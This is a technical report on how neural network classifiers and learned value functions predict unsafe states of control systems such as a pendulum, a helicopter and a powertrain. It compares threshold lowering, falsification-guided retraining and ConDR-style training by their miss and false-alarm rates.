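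Suppose a state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and it is positive from 0.300 upwards. A trained network has learned a boundary at 0.302:

N(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.302))).

The constant k controls how steeply the output rises. With a threshold of 0.5, the network misses every state from 0.300 up to 0.302, whatever the value of k. If all states are equally likely, the false-negative share is 0.2% and the miss rate is 0.29%.

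| Steepness k | Output at x = 0.301, a positive state | Distance ρ_μ from F∗ | Missed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.475 | 0.056 | 0.300 to 0.302 |
| 1,000 | 0.269 | 0.0093 | 0.300 to 0.302 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 0.0026 | 0.300 to 0.302 |

By the theorem's measure of distance, the steepest network is about 20 times better than the gentlest. In practice it misses exactly the same states and gives them outputs that look much more confident. An output near zero is therefore no evidence that a state is far from the boundary. (Lowering the threshold would move the learned boundary back towards 0.300, though the steeper the output, the lower the threshold would have to go.)

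With more variables, the wrongly labelled states fill thin strips between the true boundary and the learned one. The best network for the pendulum made two errors in 10,000 test states, both false alarms. The true boundary consists of two curves that together span about 0.96 radians of starting angle. If errors cover 0.02% of the sampled area, the learned boundary is off by an average of about 0.001 in starting speed. This estimate rests on only two errors, and the true figure could be five times as large. The estimate is still less than the uncertainty of about 0.003 that dReal would leave on the safe side of the boundary at δ = 0.001, so a more precise network would be of little use without a more precise oracle.

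The strip can also lie entirely on the safe side. Cybenko considers a closed region D, one that includes its own edge, and defines a function h that equals 1 on D and falls steadily to 0 at a distance ε from it:

h(x) = max(0, 1 − distance(x, D)/ε).

This function is continuous, so some network stays within 0.5 of it everywhere. With a threshold of 0.5, that network labels every state in D positive and every state farther than ε from D negative. If D is the positive region, the classifier has no misses, and its false alarms lie within ε of the boundary. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.004, the learned boundary would fall between 0.296 and 0.300.

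So a network with no false negatives exists, at least for a closed positive region. But the construction starts from the exact boundary of D, which training is supposed to find.

### How large the network must be

Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires, but they show that a network with n hidden units can match any n labelled points exactly. A network with 20,000 hidden units could memorise a training set of 20,000 states, but it might mislabel the states between them.

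Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, worked out the size needed for functions that jump across a smooth boundary. Let d be the number of variables and ε the average difference between the network's output and the correct label over a region of unit volume. Let β measure the smoothness of the boundary. A boundary with kinks but no sudden breaks has β = 1, while one whose direction also changes in a controlled way has β = 2. They constructed networks with at most

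c · ε^(−(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights, where c depends on d, β and the shape of the region but not on ε. The number of layers does not depend on ε either. At a threshold of 0.5, every wrongly labelled state contributes at least 0.5 to the difference, so the wrongly labelled volume is at most 2ε.

They also proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no design can do better on all such functions. We can see where the exponent comes from by dividing the boundary into about h^(−(d−1)) patches of width h. Each patch can bulge outwards by about h^β, or not, without making the boundary less smooth. If the network gets all the patches wrong, the wrongly labelled volume is about h^β. To keep the error below that, its weights have to encode whether each patch bulges, for most of the patches. Setting h^β = ε gives the formula.

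The lower bound holds for almost any type of unit, including the hyperbolic tangent, but it requires a limit on how many digits each weight can have. Without that limit, a few weights can hold any amount of information. Petersen and Voigtlaender cite an earlier result that, with one extraordinarily complicated squashing function, a network with hidden layers of 3d and 6d + 3 units can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. For the pendulum, those layers would have 6 and 15 units, and the digits of the weights would hold all the information.

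The same patches give a rough idea of how much data is needed. A uniformly drawn state reveals a bulge only if it falls inside the bulge, which has a volume of about h^(d−1+β), so an engineer would need about ε^(−(d−1+β)/β) labelled states. The table shows what a tenfold reduction in error would require in the worst case.

| Model | Variables | Increase in weights, β = 1 | Increase in weights, β = 2 | Increase in labelled states, β = 2 |
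|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10 times | 3 times | 32 times |
| Cruise control | 3 | 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Quadcopter | 7 | 1 million times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Helicopter | 29 | 10²⁸ times | 10¹⁴ times | 10¹⁵ times |

Hybrid automata may often belong in the β = 1 column, because a switch between modes can put a kink in the boundary.

These figures are for the hardest boundary of each kind, and a real machine may have a much easier one. Petersen and Voigtlaender show, for example, that if the label depends on the d variables only through k smooth combinations of them, the exponent becomes (k − 1)/β, which does not depend on d. A helicopter's altitude over the next five time units might depend mostly on its current altitude, its vertical speed and a few combinations of the other 27 variables. Its classifier would then need far fewer weights than the bottom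 row shows.

### How many labelled states it takes

Even when a good network exists, training on examples may not find it. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, studied the case where the function to be learned is itself a ReLU network of known design, so a perfect answer exists. They showed that the number of samples any training method needs to guarantee a given accuracy at every input, rather than on average, grows exponentially with the depth of the network and the number of input variables.

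The target functions are continuous, which makes them closer to the value function than to F∗. An engineer who wants to trust a computed safety margin in every state needs this kind of accuracy. The result concerns the worst function in the class, so it rules out a general guarantee that a certain practical number of samples will always be enough, though a network could still succeed on a particular machine.

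*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* gives a similar result for the neighbouring problem of reconstructing the set of states that a system can occupy at time T from the endpoints of simulated runs. The researchers measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. They chose this measure because an estimate can cover nearly all the probability and still leave out a small region far from everything else. The universal approximation theorem has the same weakness, because missing a small, isolated pocket of positive states barely changes ρ_μ.

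To reach accuracy r for every system in the class they study, they show that the number of samples must grow roughly as

(e^(LT)/r)ⁿ,

where n is the number of variables and L limits how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. Two runs that start a small distance apart can end up e^(LT) times as far apart, so covering the endpoints at spacing r may require starting points at spacing r · e^(−LT). Suppose LT = 1, the required accuracy is a tenth of the initial set's radius, and the result should hold with 95% confidence. Their lower bound is then about 39,000 samples for four variables and 1.3 billion for eight.

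They also simulated a robot arm with two, three or four links, each of which adds an angle and a speed to the state. One set of runs used random starting states, and another used an *adversarial* method, which adjusts the starting states to look for informative endpoints. From the slopes they report, we can calculate how many times more runs it takes to halve the error.

| Variables | Random starting states | Adversarial starting states |
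|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Choosing the starting states cleverly saves a lot of simulation, but the amount needed still grows with every added link. The lower bound covers only independent random samples, so a better adaptive method might save more. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) likewise say in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that methods that exploit a system's structure need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

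Reconstructing a set to within a fixed distance everywhere is harder than labelling most states correctly, so these numbers do not apply directly to state classifiers. The effect of the time bound probably does carry over in some form. When neighbouring trajectories separate quickly, a tiny change in the current state can determine whether the machine is unsafe much later, and the boundary can become more intricate as T grows. This does not happen in every system. In the controlled pendulum, for example, damping pulls neighbouring trajectories together.

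### What more data and more inputs did in practice

Phan and colleagues got much better experimental results than the worst case. They trained their standard network on 20,000 uniformly drawn states and then on a million.

| Model | False-negative share, 20,000 states | False-negative share, 1 million states | All errors, 20,000 states | All errors, 1 million states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 0.84% | 0.04% | 1.51% | 0.08% |
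| Powertrain | 1.28% | 0.33% | 3.32% | 0.75% |

With 50 times as much data and the same number of weights, the helicopter network made about one-nineteenth as many errors. The patch argument gives a comparable improvement for a smooth boundary in two variables, but a far smaller one in 29 variables.

Coverage of the state space cannot explain this. Splitting the range of each of the helicopter's variables in half creates 2²⁹, or about 537 million, cells, and a million states leave more than 99.8% of them empty. The nearest-neighbour rule failed on such sparse data, so the network must have learned some simpler pattern that also holds in cells with no data. This fits the idea that only a few combinations of the variables matter.

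The powertrain has far fewer variables than the helicopter, but its network improved much less. If its false-negative share kept falling at the same rate, the network would need more than 400 million labelled states to reach the helicopter's 0.04%. This estimate is a crude extrapolation from two measurements, and the 0.04% is only about four misses in 10,000 test states. Still, the comparison suggests that the shape of the boundary matters more than the number of variables. Phan and colleagues attribute the powertrain's difficulty to its highly nonlinear dynamics.

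The tests that added the neuron model's constants as inputs support the same conclusion. If the 110,000 training states formed a regular grid, there would be about 48 points along each axis with one varied constant, 10 with three and 5 with five. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy came with the third constant, which adds an abrupt new boundary, whereas a network that relied on dense coverage should have become steadily worse with each added constant.

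For the other four models, larger training sets brought no significant improvement, so the remaining errors must have other causes. According to Hornik and colleagues, a network can fail because it has too few hidden units, because learning was inadequate, or because the inputs do not determine the correct output. The last reason does not apply to these test models, since F∗ is a function of the full state. It would apply to a real drone whose classifier receives no reading of the payload's weight, because the same inputs could be safe on one flight and unsafe on the next.

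Having too few units can explain why the smallest networks did poorly, but not why larger ones overfitted on some models. A wider layer can represent anything a narrower one can, since training could set the extra weights to zero. So when a wider network does worse on new states, training failed to find weights that would have done at least as well as the narrower network's.

An engineer can often tell these cases apart by comparing the error on the training states with the error on new ones. If the network labels its training states almost perfectly but fails on new states, more labelled states or a smaller network may help. If it does badly even on the training states, more data of the same kind probably won't help. The engineer would do better to try a larger network, restart the training from different weights, or check whether an important variable is missing from the input.

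## Reducing missed unsafe states

Some errors remain after more data and a larger network stop helping, but an engineer can still influence whether they are misses or false alarms. Lowering the threshold takes the least effort because it needs no new training. Searching for misses and retraining on them takes more effort, and designing the training so that errors tend to be false alarms takes the most. All three methods usually add false alarms as they remove misses, so they can be compared by the number of extra false alarms per avoided miss. By the cost rule, the trade is worth making if one miss is worse than that many false alarms.

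### Lowering the threshold

In the one-dimensional example, a state x is positive from 0.300 upwards, but the network has learned a boundary at 0.302. Its output reaches the threshold θ at

x = 0.302 + ln(θ/(1 − θ))/k,

where k is the steepness of the output. With k = 1,000, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the boundary to 0.302 − 2.197/1,000, or about 0.2998. The classifier now catches every positive state. Its only errors are false alarms between 0.2998 and 0.300, which make up 0.02% of all states.

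| Steepness k | Boundary at a threshold of 0.1 | Highest threshold that leaves no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2800 | 0.450 |
| 1,000 | 0.2998 | 0.119 |
| 10,000 | 0.3018 | 0.000000002 |

In practice, a network's output rises gently across some parts of the boundary and steeply across others. Lowering the threshold therefore moves the boundary a long way where the output rises gently, which may add many false alarms, and hardly at all where it rises steeply. If the output is very close to zero throughout a region of positive states, no practical threshold will catch them.

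Phan and colleagues tried lower thresholds on four of their six systems. They left out the pendulum and the cruise control, whose false-negative shares were already at or below 0.01%. For the neuron, a threshold of 0.06 left no misses among the test states and cost 0.37 percentage points of accuracy. For the powertrain, a threshold of 0.34 cut the false-negative share from 0.33% to 0.21% and cost 0.1 points. With 10,000 test states, their figures translate into these counts:

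| System | Change in threshold | Misses avoided | False alarms added | False alarms per avoided miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.5 to 0.32 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Neuron | 0.32 to 0.06 | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Quadcopter | 0.5 to 0.28 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Quadcopter | 0.28 to 0.16 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Helicopter | 0.5 to 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Powertrain | 0.5 to 0.34 | 12 | 22 | 1.8 |

Removing the first misses adds few false alarms, but removing the last ones adds more because the threshold has to pass the outputs of many negative states to reach them. An engineer who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms should still accept every change in the table. The counts are small, and Phan and colleagues describe no separate set of states for choosing the thresholds, so these settings would probably do a little worse on new states. The ranking method of Tong, Feng and Li avoids that problem by using held-out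 positive states.

### Weighting the classes during training

An engineer can also build the preference into training by multiplying the loss on every positive example by a weight w. If a fraction p of the examples with a given input are positive, the ideal output becomes

wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With w = 9, this reaches 0.5 when p = 0.1, so in the ideal case a ninefold weight has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.1. Lowering the threshold is more convenient because changing the weight requires retraining the network.

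In a deterministic system whose full state the network receives, p is either 0 or 1, and the formula gives the same output for every w. The weight can then matter only where the network fails to fit the labels. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) shows this in experiments on image classifiers. Widely differing class weights shifted the decision boundary early in training, but after many passes through the data the networks reached similar solutions. Leaving out some examples of one class had a lasting effect, which is a reason to prefer balanced sampling to weighting.

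A later study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of class weights fades. The effect remained clear with L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

State classifiers with a few hundred weights cannot fit every label as easily as those image networks, and their training usually stops early. Class weights may therefore work better on them. An engineer can test this by training with two very different values of w and comparing how many unsafe states each classifier misses.

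Training can also put the extra weight on the errors themselves. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a final training phase that multiplies the loss wherever the network wrongly labels a state safe. The paper calls such an error a "false positive" because it treats "safe" as the positive class. Feng and colleagues use the same convention in their gradient-free method, so their false-positive rate corresponds to the miss rate in this report.

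### Searching for misses and retraining

A threshold cannot fix confident misses, and a random test sample may contain very few of them. Phan and colleagues therefore search for them deliberately, in a procedure they call *falsification-guided adaptation*:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Search for positive states that it labels negative.
3. Add these states to the training data and continue training.
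4. Repeat until the search finds no more misses.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate states, scores them, and creates new candidates by combining and randomly altering the best ones. It tries to minimise

o(s) = 1/(8(N(s) − b(s))²),

where N(s) is the network's output and b(s) is the oracle's label, 1 or 0. A positive state with an output of 0.9 scores 12.5. If the output is 0.3 the score falls to 0.26, and at 0.01 it is 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, all wrongly labelled states score between 0.125 and 0.5. A false alarm with an output of 0.7 scores the same as a miss with an output of 0.3, so the search finds both kinds of error. Phan and colleagues discard the false alarms and retrain on all the misses, including those that do not have the best scores.

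The method takes more computation than a threshold change, mainly because the oracle has to label every candidate. This labeling is manageable with a fast simulator but could be very slow with dReal.

The number of misses per search fell from hundreds or thousands to zero on the neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter. After 5 to 10 rounds, the classifiers also missed no unsafe states among the 10,000 test states, and false alarms had risen only slightly.

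The method worked much less well on the powertrain. The search still found about 70 misses per round, with little change over time. After 150 rounds, the share of false negatives had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15%, while the share of false positives had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. In 10,000 states, that is 18 fewer misses and 241 more false alarms, or about 13 false alarms per avoided miss. Lowering the original classifier's threshold to 0.34 had removed 12 misses and added 22 false alarms, which is two-thirds of the reduction with less than a tenth of the added false alarms. Removing another six misses that way would probably have added more false alarms per miss, so it is unclear from these figures which method is better at a false-negative share of 0.15%.

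False alarms probably rose in part because all the added examples are positive. Each round raises the network's outputs around these examples, including its outputs for nearby negative states. New misses also kept appearing, which suggests that correcting the boundary in one place made it less accurate in another. This could happen if the network is too small to represent the powertrain's boundary.

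### What the convergence theorem establishes

Phan and colleagues also offer a theorem: for any η between 0 and 1, the set of misses converges to the empty set with probability at least 1 − η. They make these assumptions about every round:

- The network correctly labels all positive training states, and its false-positive share on the training states is no larger than on new states.
- If any miss exists, the search finds at least one.

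The proof uses a bound by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. With probability at least 1 − η, the error on new states exceeds the error on the training states by at most

f(m) = √{[D(ln(2m/D) + 1) − ln(η/4)]/m}.

Here m is the number of training states and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the network can produce. Phan and colleagues split each error into misses and false alarms. By the first assumption, there are no misses on the training states, and the false-alarm terms can only lower the bound on misses. The false-negative share on new states is therefore at most f(m), which tends to zero as m grows.

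The algebra is correct, but Vapnik's bound applies only to training states drawn independently from the same distribution as the new states. The loop starts with a fixed number of such states and adds others because the current network fails on them, so the independent sample never grows. Even a large independent sample guarantees little. If η = 0.05 and D = 261, the number of weights and biases in the pendulum network, which is probably too low a value for D, then f is about 0.28 for 20,000 independent states and 0.05 for a million. Phan and colleagues themselves describe bounds of this type as very conservative and of little practical use.

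*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) reports the same difficulty with a related monitor. Its method retrains the predictor on states about which the current predictor is uncertain. This changes the data distribution, so the theoretical guarantees of conformal prediction no longer hold, although the measured coverage typically improves. Similarly, the 2018 loop's choice of training states can improve the classifier while making the theorem inapplicable.

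The assumption about the search is also very strong. If it were true, a search that found nothing would prove that no misses remained, whatever the distribution of the training data. A genetic algorithm cannot guarantee this, because it can easily overlook a small, isolated pocket of positive states. The proof also assumes that if the false-negative share tends to zero, the misses eventually disappear. But if a strip of misses halves in width every round, its share tends to zero and some misses always remain. Finally, the conclusion puts no limit on false alarms, so a network that labelled every state positive would satisfy it.

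### Wider searches and exact checks

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier training method for stopping its search too soon. The search follows the network's gradients from a starting state and explores only the neighbourhood of that state, so it can report no violation while unsafe states remain elsewhere.

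The networks learn a safe region for a fixed controller. Every state in the region must respect the safety limits, and a system in any of these states must still be in the region one time step later. A system that starts in the region therefore stays safe indefinitely. Checking both conditions at a given state does not require simulating a long trajectory.

Clement and colleagues sample states from the whole space, label those that violate a condition, and train many randomised decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the space into boxes. With high confidence, the boxes that the trees agree on cover a chosen fraction of the violating volume, such as 95%. The network is then trained on new violations drawn from these boxes. Once several rounds produce no new violations, an exact verifier checks the whole region using mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that can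 represent a ReLU network exactly. The verifier either proves the conditions or returns a counterexample, so the result doesn't depend on the search finding every violation.

The proof requires the region to exclude all unsafe states, but in practice the region also excludes many safe ones. The table gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of truly safe states outside the proved region, averaged over three training runs.

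| System | Variables | False-alarm rate, local search | False-alarm rate, search by boxes | Total time, local search | Total time, search by boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | No proof within 150 minutes | 38.4% | – | 1,729 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 54.1% | 55.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
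| Robot arm | 6 | 51.0% | 30.1% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The wider search saved time in every case and greatly enlarged the proved region for the robot arm. It did not help with the region for the cart and pole, which has a curved boundary that boxes approximate poorly. On the robot arm, purely random sampling produced no proof within 5,000 rounds, while the search by boxes needed about 2,100.

A false-alarm rate of 30% or 55% would be unacceptable in many machines. The proof also applies to a small network trained to imitate the controlled system. It holds for the system's real equations only if the network matches them exactly throughout the proved region, and Clement and colleagues assume that it does.

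### Training to err on the safe side

For the question of whether the best control can avoid the unsafe set, DeepReach trains its network on an equation. The engineer can then change how the loss treats each direction of error. Write

r = ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V).

A positive r tends to push the learned value V above the true one, so an unsafe state may appear safe. A negative r tends to enlarge the predicted unsafe region. DeepReach penalises positive and negative r equally.

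Jang and Xiao (2026) argue in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that even an almost perfect fit can err on the unsafe side. They consider a system without disturbances and a learned function W that satisfies DeepReach's equation at almost every point and has the correct values at τ = 0. While W is below g, the present distance to the unsafe set, no control can make W rise along a trajectory. W must equal g somewhere on each trajectory, at the latest when no time remains. The starting value of W is therefore at least the smallest value of g on any trajectory, including the one that stays farthest from the unsafe set. This means W can never be below the true value, so any error makes a state look safer than it is.

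W can exceed the true value because the control that would keep W constant may steer the system along a kink, where W's slope is undefined and the equation imposes no condition. Trained networks fit the equation less closely and err in both directions. Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's value was above the true one at 34% of states in the three-variable pursuit problem, Air3D, and at 53% in the six-variable version, Air6D.

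Their method, ConDR (November 2026), first restricts the form of the learned value:

V(τ, x) = g(x) − τ ln(1 + e^(N(τ, x))).

The logarithm is always positive, so V cannot exceed g, whatever the weights of the network N. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three averages:

- *L_diff*, the average of max(0, r + ε), penalises values of r above −ε. The safety margin ε is 0.02 in most of the tests.
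- *L_deg*, the average of min(|r + ε|, g − V), is small only if r is close to −ε or V is close to g at almost every point. It stops the network from calling everything unsafe.
- *L_opt*, the average of max(0, −(r + ε)), adds a mild penalty for being too cautious.

The weights are 1, 1.2 and 0.15. The boat from the earlier example shows their effect. The current can push it towards the rocks 1 metre per second faster than its engine can push it away, so the true value is x − τ. Suppose the network has learned V = x − cτ instead. Then r = 1 − c, and with one second left the losses are:

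| c | Learned value | DeepReach loss | L_diff | L_deg | L_opt | ConDR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half a metre too high | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 1 | Exact | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.02 | 2 centimetres too low | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Half a metre too low | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

DeepReach penalises a half-metre error equally in both directions, while ConDR penalises errors in the dangerous direction more and aims for a value 2 centimetres below the true one. With L_diff alone, c = 1.5 and c = 100 would also score zero. In the trial that used only this term, with ε = 0, the network labelled every state unsafe.

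### Miss rates and the comparison with MADR

Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and MADR, and also trained a combination of ConDR and MADR. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs with different random starts, five for Air3D and three for Air6D.

| Method | Air3D miss rate | Air3D false-alarm rate | Air6D miss rate | Air6D false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
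| DeepReach | 0.22% ± 0.04 | 0.59% | 1.23% ± 0.24 | 0.32% |
| ConDR | 0.09% ± 0.18 | 0.71% | 0.06% ± 0.01 | 0.65% |
| MADR | 2.66% ± 0.35 | 0.21% | 1.96% ± 0.03 | 0.40% |
| ConDR with MADR | 1.72% ± 0.13 | 0.20% | 0.23% ± 0.05 | 0.52% |

On Air6D, ConDR cut DeepReach's miss rate by a factor of 20 but about doubled its false-alarm rate. Since 7.4% of Air6D's states are unsafe, this is about 3.6 extra false alarms per avoided miss.

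On Air3D the downside was about 10, and the benefit was less reliable. Four of the five ConDR networks missed no unsafe states, so the average implies that the fifth missed about 0.45% of them. The small spread among the five DeepReach runs implies that none of them had a miss rate that high. Someone who trains a single ConDR network therefore cannot count on getting the average result.

Trials with parts of the method removed suggest that the restricted form of V greatly reduces missed unsafe states. The miss rate on Air3D rose to 1.07% without it, but was 0.14% when the restricted form was combined with DeepReach's ordinary two-sided loss. The full ConDR loss with ε = 0 gave 0.21%, almost the same as DeepReach. A single run can move the average by a tenth of a percentage point, so differences of that size mean little, but the rise to 1.07% is hard to attribute to chance.

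*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) adds labels from a planner to DeepReach's training. From a sampled state, the planner tries many control sequences while the learned value function directs the disturbance, and the planner records how far the best sequence stays from the unsafe set. It then searches over disturbances while the value function directs the control. In the developers' own test on a six-variable pursuit game, MADR's unsafe region filled 7.82% of the tested space, slightly more than the true 7.51%. DeepReach's filled only 4.60%, so it must have missed at least 38% of the unsafe states.

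Teoh and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.997 with the true solution. This must refer to the safe regions, since unsafe regions of those sizes could overlap by at most 0.96. A safe-region overlap of 0.997 implies that MADR missed at most about 0.2% of the unsafe states.

The two studies used different games, with horizons of three seconds and one second. Teoh and colleagues trained for 150,000 epochs with 20,000 planner states, while Givens and colleagues trained for 15,000 epochs with 500 planner states per refinement stage. Givens and colleagues' comparison is fair in that they trained all the methods for the same number of epochs, but MADR might have missed far fewer unsafe states with more planner labels and longer training.

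### Is ConDR more than a shifted threshold?

An engineer can make any learned value function more cautious by labelling a state unsafe when V ≤ c, for some c above zero, which is equivalent to lowering a classifier's threshold. To test whether ConDR does more than this, Givens and colleagues adjusted c for each method until it met a given miss rate, then measured the volume of the predicted unsafe region. At equal miss rates, a smaller region means fewer false alarms.

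| Problem and method | Volume at a 5% miss rate | At 3% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, DeepReach | 0.0854 | 0.0876 | 0.0900 |
| Air3D, ConDR | 0.0827 | 0.0850 | 0.0882 |
| Air6D, DeepReach | 0.0716 | 0.0734 | 0.0760 |
| Air6D, ConDR | 0.0716 | 0.0736 | 0.0763 |

On Air3D, ConDR's region was smaller than DeepReach's at every miss-rate level. At a 1% miss rate, the volumes correspond to false-alarm rates of about 0.30% for ConDR and 0.50% for DeepReach. On Air6D, ConDR's region was the same size or slightly larger, with false-alarm rates of about 0.37% for ConDR and 0.34% for DeepReach. ConDR's miss-rate advantage on Air6D, the largest in the miss-rate table, could therefore come mostly from a more cautious boundary, which a shifted DeepReach network would match. But ConDR combined with MADR had the smallest region on Air6D at every level, with a volume of 0.0754 at a 1% miss rate.

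The comparison does not cover the low miss rates that matter most. All three target rates are more than ten times ConDR's average miss rates, and two methods that tie at a 1% miss rate could differ at 0.06%.

### What holds for a trained network

ConDR trains towards the exact solution V_ε of a shifted equation, in which r + ε replaces r. Givens and colleagues prove that

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V,

where V is the true value function. The exact solution V_ε therefore misses no unsafe state, and any extra states it labels unsafe have a true margin of at most ετ. For the boat, V_ε is x − 1.02τ, which adds 2 centimetres of caution with one second left.

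A trained network only approximates V_ε. The formula keeps the network's value at or below g for any weights, but the condition on r holds only as well as training has enforced it. The learned value was at or below the true value at 96% of states on Air3D and 99.4% on Air6D.

Givens and colleagues also prove that, for a trained network, if r is at most δ at every state and time, the set where the learned value is at most δT contains every truly unsafe state. It is hard to find a δ that holds everywhere, because random samples can only bound r over most of the space, with some confidence.

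*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the error in the learned value over the whole domain. dReal searches the domain for a point where the error in DeepReach's equation exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, training continues on nearby points. If it returns unsat, no such point exists, and the learned value is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true one, where ε₁ limits the error at the final time T and ε₂ limits the error in the equation. The paper's worked example has only two variables, position and velocity, and the paper describes the verification as computationally intensive. A ConDR network with half a million weights and fourteen inputs (thirteen state variables and the remaining time) is probably far too large for this approach.

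Jang and Xiao train a network to maximise the volume it calls safe while penalising violations in the dangerous direction, and they repeatedly retrain it on the worst violations they can find. On a simulated car with obstacles, theirs was the only one of seven methods to pass their checks for collisions and for unsafe states labelled safe, as long as no more than six obstacles were within range. They too present the guarantee as the goal of training, not as a property of the trained network.

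### Choosing a method

The classifier's outputs on held-out unsafe states that it missed are a good guide to whether to lower the threshold or retrain. If most of the outputs are slightly below the threshold, lowering it is likely to be enough. If several are close to zero, the engineer should search for similar states and retrain the classifier with them. It would make sense to add nearby safe states as well, to limit false alarms.

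On the powertrain, the search found as many missed unsafe states after ten rounds as it did at the start. When that happens, more rounds are a poor use of time. A larger network may help, as may additional ordinary training data, which reduced both false negatives and false positives on the powertrain.

ConDR suits optimal-control problems with known equations and too many variables to solve on a grid, and it had the lowest collision rates in Givens and colleagues' simulations. For someone who already has a DeepReach network, raising c is a sensible first step, since on Air6D it worked about as well as ConDR at miss rates of 1% to 5%.

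An engineer can also make a classifier trained on labelled states more conservative by enlarging the unsafe set before the oracle labels the states. Lowering the pendulum's limit from 45 to 44.9 degrees would reduce the boundary speed for a start at 0.5 from 1.0445 to about 1.039. That shift is about five times the best network's estimated average error, and it would turn roughly 0.2% of the sampled states into false alarms.

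Whichever method the engineer uses, they should set the threshold last, because retraining changes the network's outputs. They should set it on a fresh random sample of states that were not used in the search.

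## Measuring and guaranteeing the miss rate

A fresh random sample also shows how many unsafe states the finished classifier misses. The engineer can divide these misses by the number of all tested states, or by the number of unsafe ones, which gives the miss rate. If 0.1% of all tested states are false negatives, the miss rate is 0.2% when half of the tested states are unsafe, but 10% when only one in a hundred is.

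Phan and colleagues report false negatives as a share of all test states. Half the states in their balanced test sets are positive, so the miss rate is twice that share. The table gives both figures for the deep network with sigmoid units, trained on 20,000 states. The last column gives approximate 99% confidence intervals for the miss rate, based on about 5,000 positive test states.

| System | False-negative share | Miss rate | 99% interval for the miss rate |
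|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0–0.11% |
| Cruise control | 0% | 0% | 0–0.11% |
| Quadcopter | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.01–0.25% |
| Neuron | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Helicopter | 0.79% | 1.6% | 1.2–2.1% |
| Powertrain | 0.86% | 1.7% | 1.3–2.3% |

(If the 2018 paper is the one with swapped column labels, the miss rates for the quadcopter and the neuron become 0.28% and 0.10%.)

Givens and colleagues do not state their denominator, but their overlap figures confirm that they report miss rates. For DeepReach on the six-variable pursuit problem, they list an overlap of 0.950 between the learned and true unsafe regions, meaning the volume the two regions share divided by the volume they cover together. Their 1.23% of false negatives gives an overlap of 0.949 if it is a fraction of the unsafe states, but only 0.80 if it is a fraction of all states. Even after conversion, ranking these networks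 against Phan and colleagues' would mean little, because the two groups answer different questions about different machines.

### What zero misses prove

If the true miss rate is m, the chance that n independently drawn positive states include no miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. When a test finds no misses, the upper end of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which Phan and colleagues use, is the value of m at which this chance falls to a small cut-off. For a 99% interval the cut-off is 0.5%, because the method splits the remaining 1% equally between the two ends. The same calculation works for the false-negative share if n is the number of all tested states. With no misses in 10,000 states, the upper end is 0.053%, which the 2018 paper rounds up to 0.06%.

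The limit for the miss rate is higher because only the positive states count toward it. A uniform pendulum sample of 10,000 states contains about 1,250 positive ones, so a classifier that misses none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 0.42%.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, an engineer has to test the classifier on about 3/m positive states and find no misses. For a limit of one in a million, that means about 3 million positive states. If one state in a hundred is positive and the engineer samples at random, the oracle has to label about 300 million states to find that many. At 10 milliseconds per label, 3 million labels take about eight hours and 300 million take about five weeks. Running the system backwards finds positive states faster, but the bound then holds only for the uneven mix of states that this method produces.

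The interval accounts only for sampling error. It is valid only if the engineer fixed the classifier before looking at the test states, which was probably not true of the neuron model's threshold of 0.06. The labels must also be correct, but a simulator time step of 0.2 alone would mislabel more pendulum states than the interval's upper limit of 5.3 in 10,000. The result applies only to states drawn in the same way as the test states, and the cruise controller's classifier did much worse on visited states than on uniformly sampled ones.

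### A test that decides how long to run

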